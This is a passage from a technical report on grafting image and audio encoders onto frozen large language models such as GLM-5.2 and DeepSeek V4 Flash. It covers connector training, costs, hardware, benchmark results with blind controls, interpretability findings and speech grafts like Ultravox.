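a480 didn't try to reuse Baseten's connector, which wouldn't have worked because the two language models take vectors of different lengths. It credits Baseten for the overall construction and for a model card that plainly states where each part came from and what hardware the model needs.

The motive was commercial. a480 works on WebBrain, which builds agents that operate a web browser for the user. These agents need to know where buttons are and what charts look like, and a page's text often doesn't contain that information. In WebBrain's own comparison of American and Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash was the cheapest to run in its class, but it accepted only text. Users of GLM-5.2 had the same complaint. In *视觉功能建议与致谢!谢谢.../Vision Suggestion and Acknowledgments!Tks*, VaLtEc-BoY asked Z.ai to train a version with vision because agents built on GLM-5.2 had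 to pass every image to a second model.

0xSero was also interested in agents. Baseten had trained on general questions about pictures, but 0xSero started with 30,850 screenshots, each paired with an instruction and the position of the correct click. 0xSero later added 85,391 examples of art, design, colour and hardware.

Baseten has since repeated the method on its own. Lee and colleagues trained a connector for GLM-5.3 with the same data and procedure they had used for GLM-5.2. a480 also offers a second package for DeepSeek's July update. Once someone has done the engineering for one version of a model, adding a connector to the next version mostly takes computing time, at least if the developer keeps the design similar.

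### Failed and unfinished attempts

0xSero's connector had not learned to align images with the language model. In Baseten's July run, the loss fell suddenly after about 900 steps. 0xSero used the same batch size and learning rate, but its loss had not dropped this way by 1,750 steps. *fable-glm-vision* described the connector as work in progress at 800 steps.

The later model card nevertheless suggests that alignment is near, because the connector's output varies about 5,000 times as much across an image as that of an untrained connector. This variation means that different parts of an image produce different vectors, but it is no evidence that the language model can use them.

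In a direct test on 50 screenshots, the model wrote a well-formed click position for 46, but the clicks missed their targets by an average of 564 units on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction. The typical click was no better than a guess, since two random points on such a grid are about 521 units apart on average. The card nevertheless describes the clicks as being in the right general region. Four clicks landed within 100 units of the target, where random clicking would produce one or two, but four is too few to support a firm conclusion.

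The reason for the failure is unclear, because 0xSero changed several things at once. To fit GLM-5.2 onto four graphics processors, 0xSero kept only 32 of its 256 experts and compressed the rest of the model to about four bits per parameter, which reduced it to 194 gigabytes. Removing so many experts may have damaged the language model too much for any connector to compensate. The training data also differed, and a longer run might still have succeeded.

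a480's graft works, but its checks are incomplete. The version that people download had passed two live tests with images when a480 wrote the card. A full comparison of its answers to text-only prompts with those of the original model was still on the to-do list. Freezing the weights guarantees identical answers only if the software around them also does identical arithmetic, and a480 had to alter the software that assigns tokens to experts. umans-ai describes its DeepSeek graft as a starting point for further training.

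People who try to graft vision onto a language model and fail rarely publish a model card, so the public record probably makes grafting look easier than it is. Even Lee and colleagues leave failed and preliminary work out of their computing totals.

### What the $2,000 covers

The best-known price for a graft is about $2,000, for a480's DeepSeek connector. The figure comes from Daily News' *Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision via a 40M-Parameter Connector*, a short digest item that doesn't specify what the sum includes. It is second-hand, since a480's model card gives no price, but a rough calculation can test whether it is plausible.

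a480 trained on 100,000 examples of at most 2,048 tokens each. Running one token forward through a language model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Tracing the error back to the connector takes about two more. Ordinary training needs a further two to work out how each weight should change, and a frozen model has no use for those. With 13 billion active parameters, one pass through the data comes to

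$$100{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 \times 13 \times 10^{9} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. This is an estimate. It treats every example as having the maximum length, which makes it too high, and it leaves out the encoder and the attention calculations, which makes it slightly too low. Training software often saves memory by doing the forward calculation twice, and that would raise the total to about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$. For scale, pre-training a model of this size on ten trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, would take about 70,000 times as much as the first figure.

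An H200, one of the NVIDIA data-centre processors that a480 used, can do at most roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second. At that speed, one processor would finish the whole run in about three hours. Real training is much slower because the processors spend most of their time moving data and waiting for one another. 0xSero's pace is a more realistic guide, even though the model was different. That run processed 64 examples every 57 seconds on four H100s, which preceded the H200 and have less memory. At that pace, 100,000 examples would take about 25 hours, or 99 processor-hours.

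Suppose a processor rents for $3 an hour. This price is an assumption, and actual prices vary with the provider and the contract.

| Item | Processor-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over a480's data at an H200's top speed | 3 | $9 |
| The same number of examples at 0xSero's pace | 99 | about $300 |
| What $2,000 would buy | 667 | $2,000 |
| All experiments that Lee and colleagues count | 5,860 | about $17,600 |

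So $2,000 is believable, though it is probably more than the final training run alone cost. a480's card lists other work that needed processors: checking that the connector could memorise a small sample, trial runs to choose the mixture of data, encoding 100,000 images, and testing the finished model on newer B200 processors. Memory also added to the cost. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a480 needed at least five of them for the 570-gigabyte training copy, and providers commonly rent them in groups of eight. Eight processors at $3 an hour each cost $24 an hour, whether they are training or sitting idle while someone fixes a bug, so $2,000 pays for about three and a half days.

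None of these figures includes a480's working time, which may well have been the largest cost. They also apply only if someone else has already paid for the encoder and the language model.

GLM-5.2 has about 40 billion active parameters, so each token takes three times as much computation. Baseten's July run made two passes over 66,000 images. Baseten doesn't say how long its examples were, but if they were as long as a480's, the first round of training took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The computation for the reinforcement learning that followed is harder to estimate, because the model generated hundreds of solutions for every update.

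The last row of the table gives an upper bound on the cost of a serious research project. It covers connectors for seven language models, comparisons between training variants and a study of GLM-5.2's internals, all run on a mix of H100, H200 and B200 processors. The B200 hours would cost more than $3 each, but the project used only 120 of them.

### What it takes to run a grafted model

An encoder and a connector add about one gigabyte to a model of several hundred gigabytes, so a grafted GLM-5.2 needs nearly the same hardware as the original. At full precision, *GLM-5.2-VL* takes about 1.4 terabytes of processor memory. Willison put the same files at 1.51 terabytes, and the lower figure apparently uses binary units. Most users will want a compressed version. Baseten offers one at about eight bits per parameter, and its *GLM-5.2-Vision (NVFP4)* describes another at about four. *GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision*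 combines Baseten's connector with a three-bit version of the language model, which its publisher tested on workstation cards.

| Grafted model | Size of the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5.2-VL*, full precision | 1.4 TB | 8 B300s, or 16 processors with 141 GB each |
| Baseten, 8-bit | 757 GB | 8 B200s or 8 H200s |
| Baseten, 4-bit | 466 GB | 8 B200s, or 4 with a shorter maximum prompt |
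| *GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision*, 3-bit | about 280 GB (estimate) | 4 workstation cards with 96 GB each |
| a480's DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4-bit | 168 GB | 4 B200s |

Compression reduces the memory a model needs but can make it much slower. The four-bit edition of *GLM-5.2-VL* from autotrust needs 417 gigabytes instead of 1.4 terabytes, but it generates about two tokens per second, compared with 80 for the full version. That is fast enough for experiments but far too slow for a service. CosmicRaisins runs Baseten's graft on four linked desktop machines, which requires a version of GLM-5.2 with some of its experts removed. 0xSero's training also needed such a version.

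Renting eight H200s around the clock at the assumed $3 per GPU-hour would cost about $17,500 a month. In the first four days, the rental would cost as much as a480's connector reportedly did. But an organisation that already runs GLM-5.2 has the processors paid for, so it can add image input at almost no extra cost.

People without such machines can rent them through Baseten, whose repository includes ready-made settings for its hosting service. A customer creates an account, runs a few commands and gets a private copy of the grafted model that answers requests over the internet. The customer pays for the hardware only while using it and doesn't need to know how a connector works.

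A graft is an expensive option for anyone who only wants answers about pictures. DeepSeek counts an image as at most 384 tokens and charges its usual text price, which Willison gave in July as $0.14 per million input tokens. At that rate, a dollar covers the input for more than 18,000 images. Since 21 August, only people who need the weights on their own machines, whether for privacy, for further training or to avoid the provider's rules, have had a reason to run a480's graft.

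### Connectors as separate files

A connector for GLM-5.2 has 45 to 50 million parameters, or 90 to 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. 0xSero published only the connector, with instructions for downloading the encoder and the language model separately. Baseten and a480 each published all three parts as a package, so users get versions that are known to work together.

In a third arrangement, QuixiAI put Baseten's encoder and connector together in one file for llama.cpp, a program that runs compressed language models on ordinary computers as well as servers. A developer called ibrahima2222 had converted them and changed llama.cpp to accept them. Hartford reports in *GLM 5.2 Vision GGUF* that the same file works with every compatible compressed version of GLM-5.2 in the repository. Someone who already has one of these versions can add image input by downloading about another gigabyte.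 Even when compressed, the language model is far too large for a typical home computer.

This works because compression stores the language model's weights at a different precision but doesn't change the length of its input vectors. Nobody can list all the grafted versions of a model, partly because connectors also work with compressed versions. Baseten's model page shows 117 compressed versions of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face, and a user can combine a connector with one of them at home without publishing anything.

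### Who can do which part

Training a connector for a model of this size takes at most a few thousand dollars of computing and a person who can rewrite training software. a480 needed that skill to rebuild DeepSeek V4 Flash for training. Lee and colleagues needed it to study GLM-5.2's internal calculations, because they had to write gradient formulas missing from the model's compressed version. A small company, a university group or a skilled individual can do this work. It is beyond a person who only knows how to use a chatbot, although coding agents may already be reducing the skill required.

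Writing the software that runs the result is a smaller job, and one person can do it for everyone. autotrust's plug-in for vLLM is about 400 lines of code. Baseten and a480 wrote theirs for SGLang, a similar program. All three publish the code with the weights, so later users only have to install it.

Few people seem to have used the grafted models. Baseten's page for the eight-bit version showed 24 downloads in a month, and a480's showed eight. Those counts exclude Baseten's four-bit version, copies in other repositories and people who use a grafted model through a hosting service, so actual use is certainly higher. The counts are still far below the millions of monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single data-centre processor.

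## What grafted models can and cannot see

A grafted model can answer many questions about a picture without using the picture. GLM-5.2 learned a great deal about anatomy, accounting and art history from text, and exam questions often contain enough clues to identify the right option. Testers therefore need a blind control, the same test given to the same model without the images. Subtracting the blind score from the ordinary score shows how much the images contribute.

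### Why scores need a blind control

Models can answer many of the questions in MMMU, the university-level exam on which the early grafts did badly, without the images. *MMGist* (2026) gave five recent models only the text of the questions, and they answered 51.2 per cent correctly, about twice what random guessing would give. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, they reached 66.7 per cent. In some questions only one option fits the wording, and others ask for a fact the model learned in training.

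Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat human radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average and also beat the much larger models that had access to the images.

How a tester removes or blanks out the images affects the result. In the same study, GPT-5.1 scored higher when the prompt carried on as if an image were attached than when it asked for a guess without one. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested a small model, SmolVLM, on driving decisions. Replacing the road with a grey rectangle changed the decision in about 10 per cent of frames, but sending no image at all changed it in about 90 per cent. Lee and colleagues removed the image and kept the prompt text the same.

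Some newer tests hardly have this problem. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts when it wasn't given the pictures and videos.

### Results with and without images

Lee and colleagues tested their grafts on MMMU, on the harder MMMU-Pro, and on BLINK, a collection of 14 perception tasks such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. Six of the BLINK tasks use one image per question, and the other eight use several.

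| Test | Random guessing | GLM-5.2 without images | GLM-5.2 with images | Nemotron-3-Ultra without images | Nemotron-3-Ultra with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, single-image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, multi-image | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

Scores are percentages, with margins of error between 2.3 and 3.4 points. On MMMU-Pro, images add 14.5 points for GLM-5.2 and 17.2 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, but GLM-5.2 gets three quarters of its score without them. BLINK is a cleaner test of vision, because both models do no better than guessing when they have only the text. On BLINK's single-image tasks, images add 9.2 points for GLM-5.2 and 15.4 for Nemotron-3-Ultra.

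The gains are uneven. Images add 24.4 points to GLM-5.2's score on questions about the relative positions of objects and 20.2 on questions about depth, but only 4.1 on locating an object precisely. On relative reflectance, where the model must say which of two marked surfaces is darker, images lower the score by 14.1 points to 28.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's reasoning about the image, which leads it away from answers it would have guessed correctly. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 graft scored 41.0 per cent on the same task.

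MMMU shows a similar pattern by subject. With images, GLM-5.2's accounting score rises from 36.7 to 56.7 per cent, since the numbers are often in a table and missing from the question text. Its art score falls from 63.3 to 56.7 per cent. The percentages suggest about 30 questions per subject, so the drop in art is two questions and could easily be chance.

The GLM-5.2 graft barely works on questions with several images. The images raise its score by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error, and the scoring software couldn't read 44.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 1.7 per cent when the same questions came without images. Lee and colleagues replaced each unreadable answer with a random choice. If those choices were right 37.1 per cent of the time, the readable answers were right about 42 per cent of the time, so fixing the format alone would not help much. For Nemotron-3-Ultra,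 with 30 per cent unreadable, the same calculation gives about 51 per cent for the readable answers. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data, which contained only single images.

The GLM-5.3 graft scored 62.9 per cent on MMMU-Pro with images and 41.9 without. It scored higher than GLM-5.2, perhaps partly because of different generation settings. Adding moderate noise to the images, making them 50 per cent brighter and even removing all colour made no clear difference to the score. More severe damage was then tested on 180 questions to find where the model fails, and two severe levels were confirmed on the other 1,550. Making the images twelve times brighter lowered the score by 17.5 points. The heaviest noise lowered it by 21.4 points to 41.3 per cent, about what the model scores with no image.

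### Reading scores that come without a control

Most people who publish a graft report one score and no control. The card for *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, the graft with Google's encoder, lists 52.0 per cent on MMMU. GLM-5.2 scored 11.6 points higher in Lee and colleagues' test without images.

The publisher, autotrust, used all 900 questions in its test, while Lee and colleagues used 805. But even if all 468 of autotrust's correct answers fell within a set of 805, the score would be only 58.1 per cent, so the choice of questions can't explain the whole difference. Lee and colleagues also set the reasoning effort to its maximum and allowed up to 131,072 tokens per answer. autotrust had the model always pick the most probable next token, and its card gives no token limit. A short limit could greatly lower a score on exam questions. The comparison shows that 52.0 per cent on MMMU is no evidence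 that a graft of GLM-5.2 can see, but because the tests differed, it doesn't rank the two grafts or prove that autotrust's connector is useless.

For its DeepSeek graft, umans-ai reports a score of 54.56 per cent on MMMU. The model card compares this with the scores of two smaller vision models, but without DeepSeek V4 Flash's own score without images, nobody can tell how much the encoder adds. Baseten also reported no control when its July connector scored 55 per cent on MMMU-Pro. The same language model later scored 42.3 per cent without images, so the images probably contributed about 13 points. The October recipe's 56.8 per cent is within the margin of error of the July result.

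The publishers' lists of weaknesses are sometimes more useful than the scores. autotrust warns that its graft can't give precise positions in an image and is unreliable on anime, illustrations and abstract art. umans-ai lists fine spatial detail, very small text and text recognition in general as weaknesses. autotrust counts text recognition among its graft's strengths, but neither model card gives figures for it. Gröger and colleagues found that reading text and charts improved most with additional connector training, so grafts with little training may well differ most in this ability.

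### The size of the language model

Lee and colleagues used the same encoder, training data and connector design for four sizes of Qwen3, so comparing them is the fairest way to see what a larger language model adds. Lee and colleagues list GLM-5.2 at 743 billion parameters, one billion fewer than Z.ai's figure.

| Language model | MMMU-Pro | MMMU | BLINK, single-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 31.9 | 49.1 | 44.4 |
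| Qwen3, 8 billion | 41.3 | 63.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 45.3 | 62.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, 550 billion | 56.9 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| GLM-5.2, 743 billion | 56.8 | 71.4 | 50.9 |

Among the Qwen3 models, MMMU-Pro scores rise with model size up to 14 billion parameters and then stop rising. Blind scores, measured without the image, are about the same at every size, so the larger models improve by making better use of what the connector passes on, not just by guessing better from the text. Size matters less on BLINK, which requires less reasoning.

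The two large models score about 12 points higher on MMMU-Pro than the best Qwen3 graft, but they differ in more than size. They come from other families and are mixtures of experts, and Lee and colleagues trained their connectors with different software and rewards. In testing, the Qwen3 models had to finish within 6,144 tokens, while the large models could use more than twenty times as many, so some of the 12 points may come from longer reasoning.

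Since the two large models score within 0.1 points of each other, Lee and colleagues conclude that the task, not the language model, limits the score. This is hard to accept, because NVIDIA lists Kimi K2.6, whose encoder they used, at 79.4 per cent on MMMU-Pro. Neither the test nor the encoder, then, prevents a model from scoring far above 57. Both grafts used a frozen language model, a small connector and a short training run, and any of these could set the limit.

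All of these grafts use MoonViT, so they can't show whether another encoder would suit a given language model better. Encoders that learned from text have an advantage in describing pictures, as Merullo and colleagues had already found. For *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained connectors for three frozen language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and graded the captions from 1 to 10. The captions averaged 6.8 with CLIP or SigLIP and 4.4 with DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

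Robot control gave a different result. In *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, Zeng and She (2026) tested four encoders in two robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, training only a linear connector each time. With the 450-million-parameter model, SigLIP had the smallest error on both sets of tasks. With the 3.3-billion-parameter model, DINOv2 had a slightly smaller error on one set (0.0256 against 0.0267), and the top three encoders were nearly tied on the other.

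These differences are small and come from two or three runs each. The error measures how far the predicted movements were from recorded ones, and no robot or simulator successfully carried out the predicted movements. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that the best encoder for a small model will also be the best for a large one.

### Training for one skill at a time

Lee and colleagues next tested whether more training could fix the graft's weak spots. For each of nine BLINK tasks, they trained GLM-5.2's connector further on 1,000 examples of that task and left everything else frozen. They did the same with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. In these tests, they combined each question's images into one picture and took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

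| BLINK task | GLM-5.2 before | GLM-5.2 after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence | 26.2 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 53.5 |
| Visual similarity | 57.8 | 84.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 |
| Art style | 53.8 | 76.9 | 47.0 | 70.9 |
| Semantic correspondence | 23.7 | 40.3 | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| Object localisation | 47.5 | 63.1 | 45.9 | 59.0 |
| Functional correspondence | 23.8 | 33.8 | 19.2 | 16.9 |
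| Relative reflectance | 27.6 | 35.8 | 29.9 | 41.8 |
| Jigsaw | 50.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| Counting | 40.0 | 45.8 | 40.8 | 37.5 |

The largest gains are in finding the same point in two photographs, judging which pictures are alike, and matching art styles. The graft had been close to guessing on image-comparison tasks like these. Since the encoder and the language model did not change, the encoder must already have captured the necessary detail and the language model must have been able to compare it. The connector had not been passing that detail on in a usable form. Training on one task did little harm to the other 13, whose combined score changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points.

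Some tasks improved little or inconsistently. On functional correspondence, which asks for points that serve the same purpose on different objects, the score rose by 10 points on BLINK but fell from 22.2 to 19.4 per cent on unused examples from the training collection. Relative reflectance improved by only 3.6 points on such examples. The jigsaw score rose from 42.4 to 81.6 per cent on the training collection's own puzzles but by only 6 points on BLINK's, so the connector seems to have learned those particular puzzles more than the general skill. Each result comes from a single run, and a BLINK task has about 136 questions on average, so 6 points is roughly eight questions.

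Other vision models also fail to use information they have. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers about an object's colour, material or shape. For each error, they used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to check whether the right answer was there. It was there for an estimated 84.4 per cent of errors in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, or at least 77.5 and 61.0 per cent after allowing for mistakes by the probe. Making the models pay more attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence of the right answer as when it hadn't. Both models had more training on images than a graft does, so this weakness isn't specific to frozen language models.

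### Where recognition happens

When a grafted model recognises a dog, either the connector's output already represents a dog, or it represents only colours and textures, from which the language model identifies the dog. Researchers can't tell which from the scores, so they look at the vectors inside the language model.

The usual tool is the logit lens. A language model scores each possible next word $w$ by comparing its final vector with a stored vector $u_w$. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer $\ell$, scoring each word by $u_w^\top h_\ell$, where $h_\ell$ is the vector at that layer. Lee and colleagues applied it to a picture of a dog on grass. In the early layers "grass" scored highest everywhere, and "dog" began to score highest on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024)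 had found the same with LLaVA 1.5. In a second model, Qwen2-VL-2B, the lens worked best around layer 25 of 29. These results suggest that most of the recognition happens in the language model.

But the logit lens assumes that early layers represent words in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens drops this assumption. It measures how a small change in the vector at layer $\ell$ would change the final score for a word, and averages the result over several images:

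$$v_{w,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial\,(u_w^\top h_{\mathrm{final}})}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

The score for a word is then $v_{w,\ell}^\top h_\ell$. With this lens, the dog's patches in GLM-5.2 read as "dog" from layer 12 of 78. In a stricter test with six dog pictures and six cat pictures, the lens distinguished the two animals from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50.

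Lee and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the connector's output to separate objects from their backgrounds. It ranked an object patch above a background patch 96 per cent of the time, and the language model's layers improved on that by at most 3 points. They conclude that the connector's output already contains the concepts and that the language model translates them into its own vocabulary. The average image vector is almost at right angles to the average text vector at first (a cosine of 0.02) but points in nearly the same direction by the last layer (0.91).

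To test whether these directions affect the answers, the researchers added the "cat" direction to the image vectors of a dog. The score for "cat" overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, and the model's written answers changed to "cat". The model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases. Random directions and two other controls worked in at most one trial of 24.

The result holds for GLM-5.2 but not for the smaller grafts. In the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the Jacobian lens read the images poorly, and adding a direction changed at most one answer in 12, although the models named the animals correctly. Lee and colleagues point out that these models differ from GLM-5.2 in family and training as well as size. Separating an object from its background is also easier than recognising it, and the test that involves recognition covers only two animals and twelve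 pictures.

Earlier work with a different tool supports late recognition. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) studied a frozen language model with a linear connector, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector down into a few features learned from text. Image vectors fitted these features well only in the middle and later layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran a similar test and found that the delay doesn't occur in every language model.

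Krojer and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two readings. They compared image vectors with the vectors of words in real sentences, taken from throughout the language model. With this method, 68 per cent of image vectors across 15 models had a recognisable meaning, compared with 24 per cent with the logit lens. Image vectors in the first layers most resembled text vectors from around layers 8 to 16. An image therefore seems to enter the model in a form that text reaches only after several layers, and a tool designed for the form used in the first or last layer will miss it.

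A model may have a meaning early and still be unable to use it. In *Too Late to Recall* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues asked 14 vision models for facts about things they had correctly identified in a picture, and asked the corresponding text models the same questions with the thing's name written out. Eleven of the vision models did worse than their text counterparts. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scored 19 per cent, against 30 per cent for its text model. Text models look up facts about a named thing in their early layers, but the LLaVA models identified the thing in the picture only after those layers. Copying the results of the text model's early layers into the LLaVA models closed 35 per cent of the gap on average, against 16 per cent when the copies went to random positions.

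Writing out their reasoning before answering often helped models too, especially some of the larger ones. Pixtral-Large's score rose from 56 to 71 per cent. Once a model has written down the name, it can retrieve the facts as it would for any text. This may be one reason to restore a grafted model's reasoning with a second round of training.

### Naming people the connector never saw

Baseten showed its July graft a photograph of Stephen Hawking. The graft named Hawking in 26 per cent of attempts, although the name "Hawking" appears nowhere in the connector's training data. The most common wrong answers were Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer.

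The encoder is the most likely source of the link between face and name. Its ancestor SigLIP was trained on images and text from the web, where pages often name the people in their pictures. Moonshot's report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training the encoder further on material that included alt texts, the short descriptions that websites attach to images. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) found that CLIP, an earlier encoder of the same type, picked the right celebrity's name from a list of 1,000 in 43.3 per cent of cases, without specific training for the task.

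The connector then has to pass this information to a language model that was not trained on images of faces. The connector doesn't need an example of every person, because it learns one general mapping for all images. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) used photographs of 350 celebrities to fit a mapping of this kind, a single matrix that translates vectors from a face-recognition system into the space of an encoder such as CLIP. The matrix also worked for people outside that group, so matching the translated vectors against written names could identify well-known individuals.

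In Baseten's graft, GLM-5.2 supplies the person's name and everything it has read about them. The wrong answers fit this account, since all three are famous physicists. The connector apparently conveys something like "well-known physicist" more reliably than which physicist it is. Hawking's wheelchair, if visible, would also have narrowed the choice, and Baseten doesn't report testing the face separately from its surroundings.

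One person is too few to estimate how often the graft can name people. The ability also varies from person to person in jointly trained models. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures of each, but Cristiano Ronaldo in only one of four and Lionel Messi in none. If the ability comes from the encoder, a graft should be unable to name private individuals whose pictures rarely appear online with their names.

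Grafted models seem to have more trouble recognizing what is in an image than recalling facts about it. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) examined questions that require a model to identify something in an image and then recall a fact about it. Most errors were in identification, and models that were given the name answered most of the questions correctly. A better encoder could therefore let a grafted model use a lot of knowledge that its language model already has.

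### Grafts and jointly trained models

Jointly trained models still score much higher than grafted models on the same tests. The BLINK figures for the grafts combine single- and multi-image tasks, weighted by the number of questions.

| Model | Image training | MMMU-Pro | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | joint | 81.6 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | joint | 79.4 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | joint | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | joint | 69.3 | 68.9 |
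| GLM-5.3 | connector only | 62.9 | – |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | connector only | 56.9 | 50.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | connector only | 56.8 | 44.3 |

The model card *Kimi K3* also lists a score of 83.4 per cent on MMMU-Pro with tools. Test settings differ across the table. For instance, *Kimi K2.6* reports that model's scores as averages of three runs with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. These differences are unlikely to explain a lead of more than 20 points over GLM-5.2.

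Part of these models' MMMU-Pro scores also comes from the text, but Moonshot and Alibaba publish no blind controls that would show how much. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading jointly trained models on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, and found that they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without images. The GLM-5.2 graft keeps 74 per cent on MMMU-Pro, so by this measure it depends on images about as much as the commercial models did. The graft falls further behind on BLINK, where text helps much less. It scores about 35 points below Kimi K2.5 and only 5 points above its own blind score.

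Differences in training probably explain most of this. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5's encoder and language model together on 15 trillion tokens of text and images, then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for locating objects, counting them and reading text. Lee and colleagues' connector for GLM-5.2 was trained on far less data. After training on another 1,000 examples of a single task, it scored 84.4 per cent on visual similarity, so at least some of the missing abilities can be added with little extra data.

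Adding many abilities at once takes more work. Z.ai's report on its vision model, *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on more than 30 kinds of task and notes that abilities left out of this stage sometimes got worse. The model completed 75.7 per cent of the tasks in AndroidWorld, which tests how well a model can operate a phone through its screen. Lee and colleagues tested their grafts only on multiple-choice questions, which don't test whether a graft can operate a phone.

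## Audio, sensor streams and scientific data

More than seven months before Baseten added images to GLM-5.2, Ultravox (2025) added speech to GLM 4.6, an earlier Z.ai model with 355 billion parameters. Ultravox, which runs a platform for voice agents, kept GLM 4.6 frozen and announced the result as version 0.7 of its speech model on 4 December 2025. In the company's tests, GLM 4.6 followed instructions and used software tools much better than the Llama model it replaced.

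An audio graft has the same parts as an image graft. For non-visual inputs, though, the main difficulty is usually finding examples that pair the signal with text, rather than computing time. For many signals, few such examples exist.

### Speech

Many audio grafts use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The encoder takes a spectrogram (a table of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment) covering 30 seconds of sound and produces 1,500 vectors, or 50 per second. Google's audio encoder for Gemma 4 has about 305 million parameters and produces one vector every 40 milliseconds, or 25 per second, according to *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026).

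Ordinary speech comes to perhaps three or four text tokens per second, so Whisper's output would fill more than ten times as much of the prompt as a transcript. Builders therefore shorten it. The simplest way is to lay neighbouring vectors end to end, as Baseten's connector does with image patches. A standard connector in *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* (2026) joins eight vectors of 1,024 numbers into one of 8,192, and a single linear layer maps that to the 1,024 numbers that Qwen3-0.6B accepts. Khurdula, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model*, use three small layers that each combine neighbouring vectors and halve their number:

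$$1500 \rightarrow 750 \rightarrow 375 \rightarrow 188.$$

That leaves about six vectors per second.

The method is a few years old. SALMONN combined Whisper with a second audio encoder, BEATs (Jo, Lee and colleagues, *Where Does the Sound Go?*, 2026). SLAM-ASR showed that a frozen encoder, a small connector and a language model are enough for strong English speech recognition. In the standard form of this design, the builder trains only the connector (*Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, 2026).

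Ultravox trains its connector to make the language model respond to a recording as it would to the transcript. According to Ultravox's model card, the training data consist mainly of transcribed speech, to which Llama 3.1 8B added a written continuation. The frozen language model assigns probabilities to each token $y_t$ of the continuation, once with the transcript in the prompt and once with the audio. In its usual form, the loss for this kind of training is

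$$L = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(\cdot \mid \text{transcript}, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p(\cdot \mid \text{audio}, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Nobody has to write questions and answers about the recordings, because the language model supplies its own targets.

The drawback is that the targets depend only on the words. If one person says "I'm fine" cheerfully and another says it in tears, both recordings have the same target, so this loss does not train the connector to convey the difference. The code repository, fixie-ai's *Ultravox*, describes timing and emotion as things a future version should detect.

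Training version 0.4 took two to three hours on eight H100 processors, according to the repository. According to Ultravox's release notes, the next version was trained on more than 10,000 hours of speech in about 24 hours, and version 0.5 had the longest training times. The last column below again assumes a price of $3 per processor-hour.

| Version | Language model | Hours on 8 H100s | Approximate cost |
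|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | not specified | 2–3 | $50–70 |
| 0.4.1 | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 24 | $580 |
| 0.5 | Llama, 8 billion | 100 | $2,400 |
| 0.5 | Llama, 70 billion | 150 | $3,600 |

For version 0.7, Ultravox also trained the Whisper encoder, on eight B200s, but hasn't published the training time.

The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

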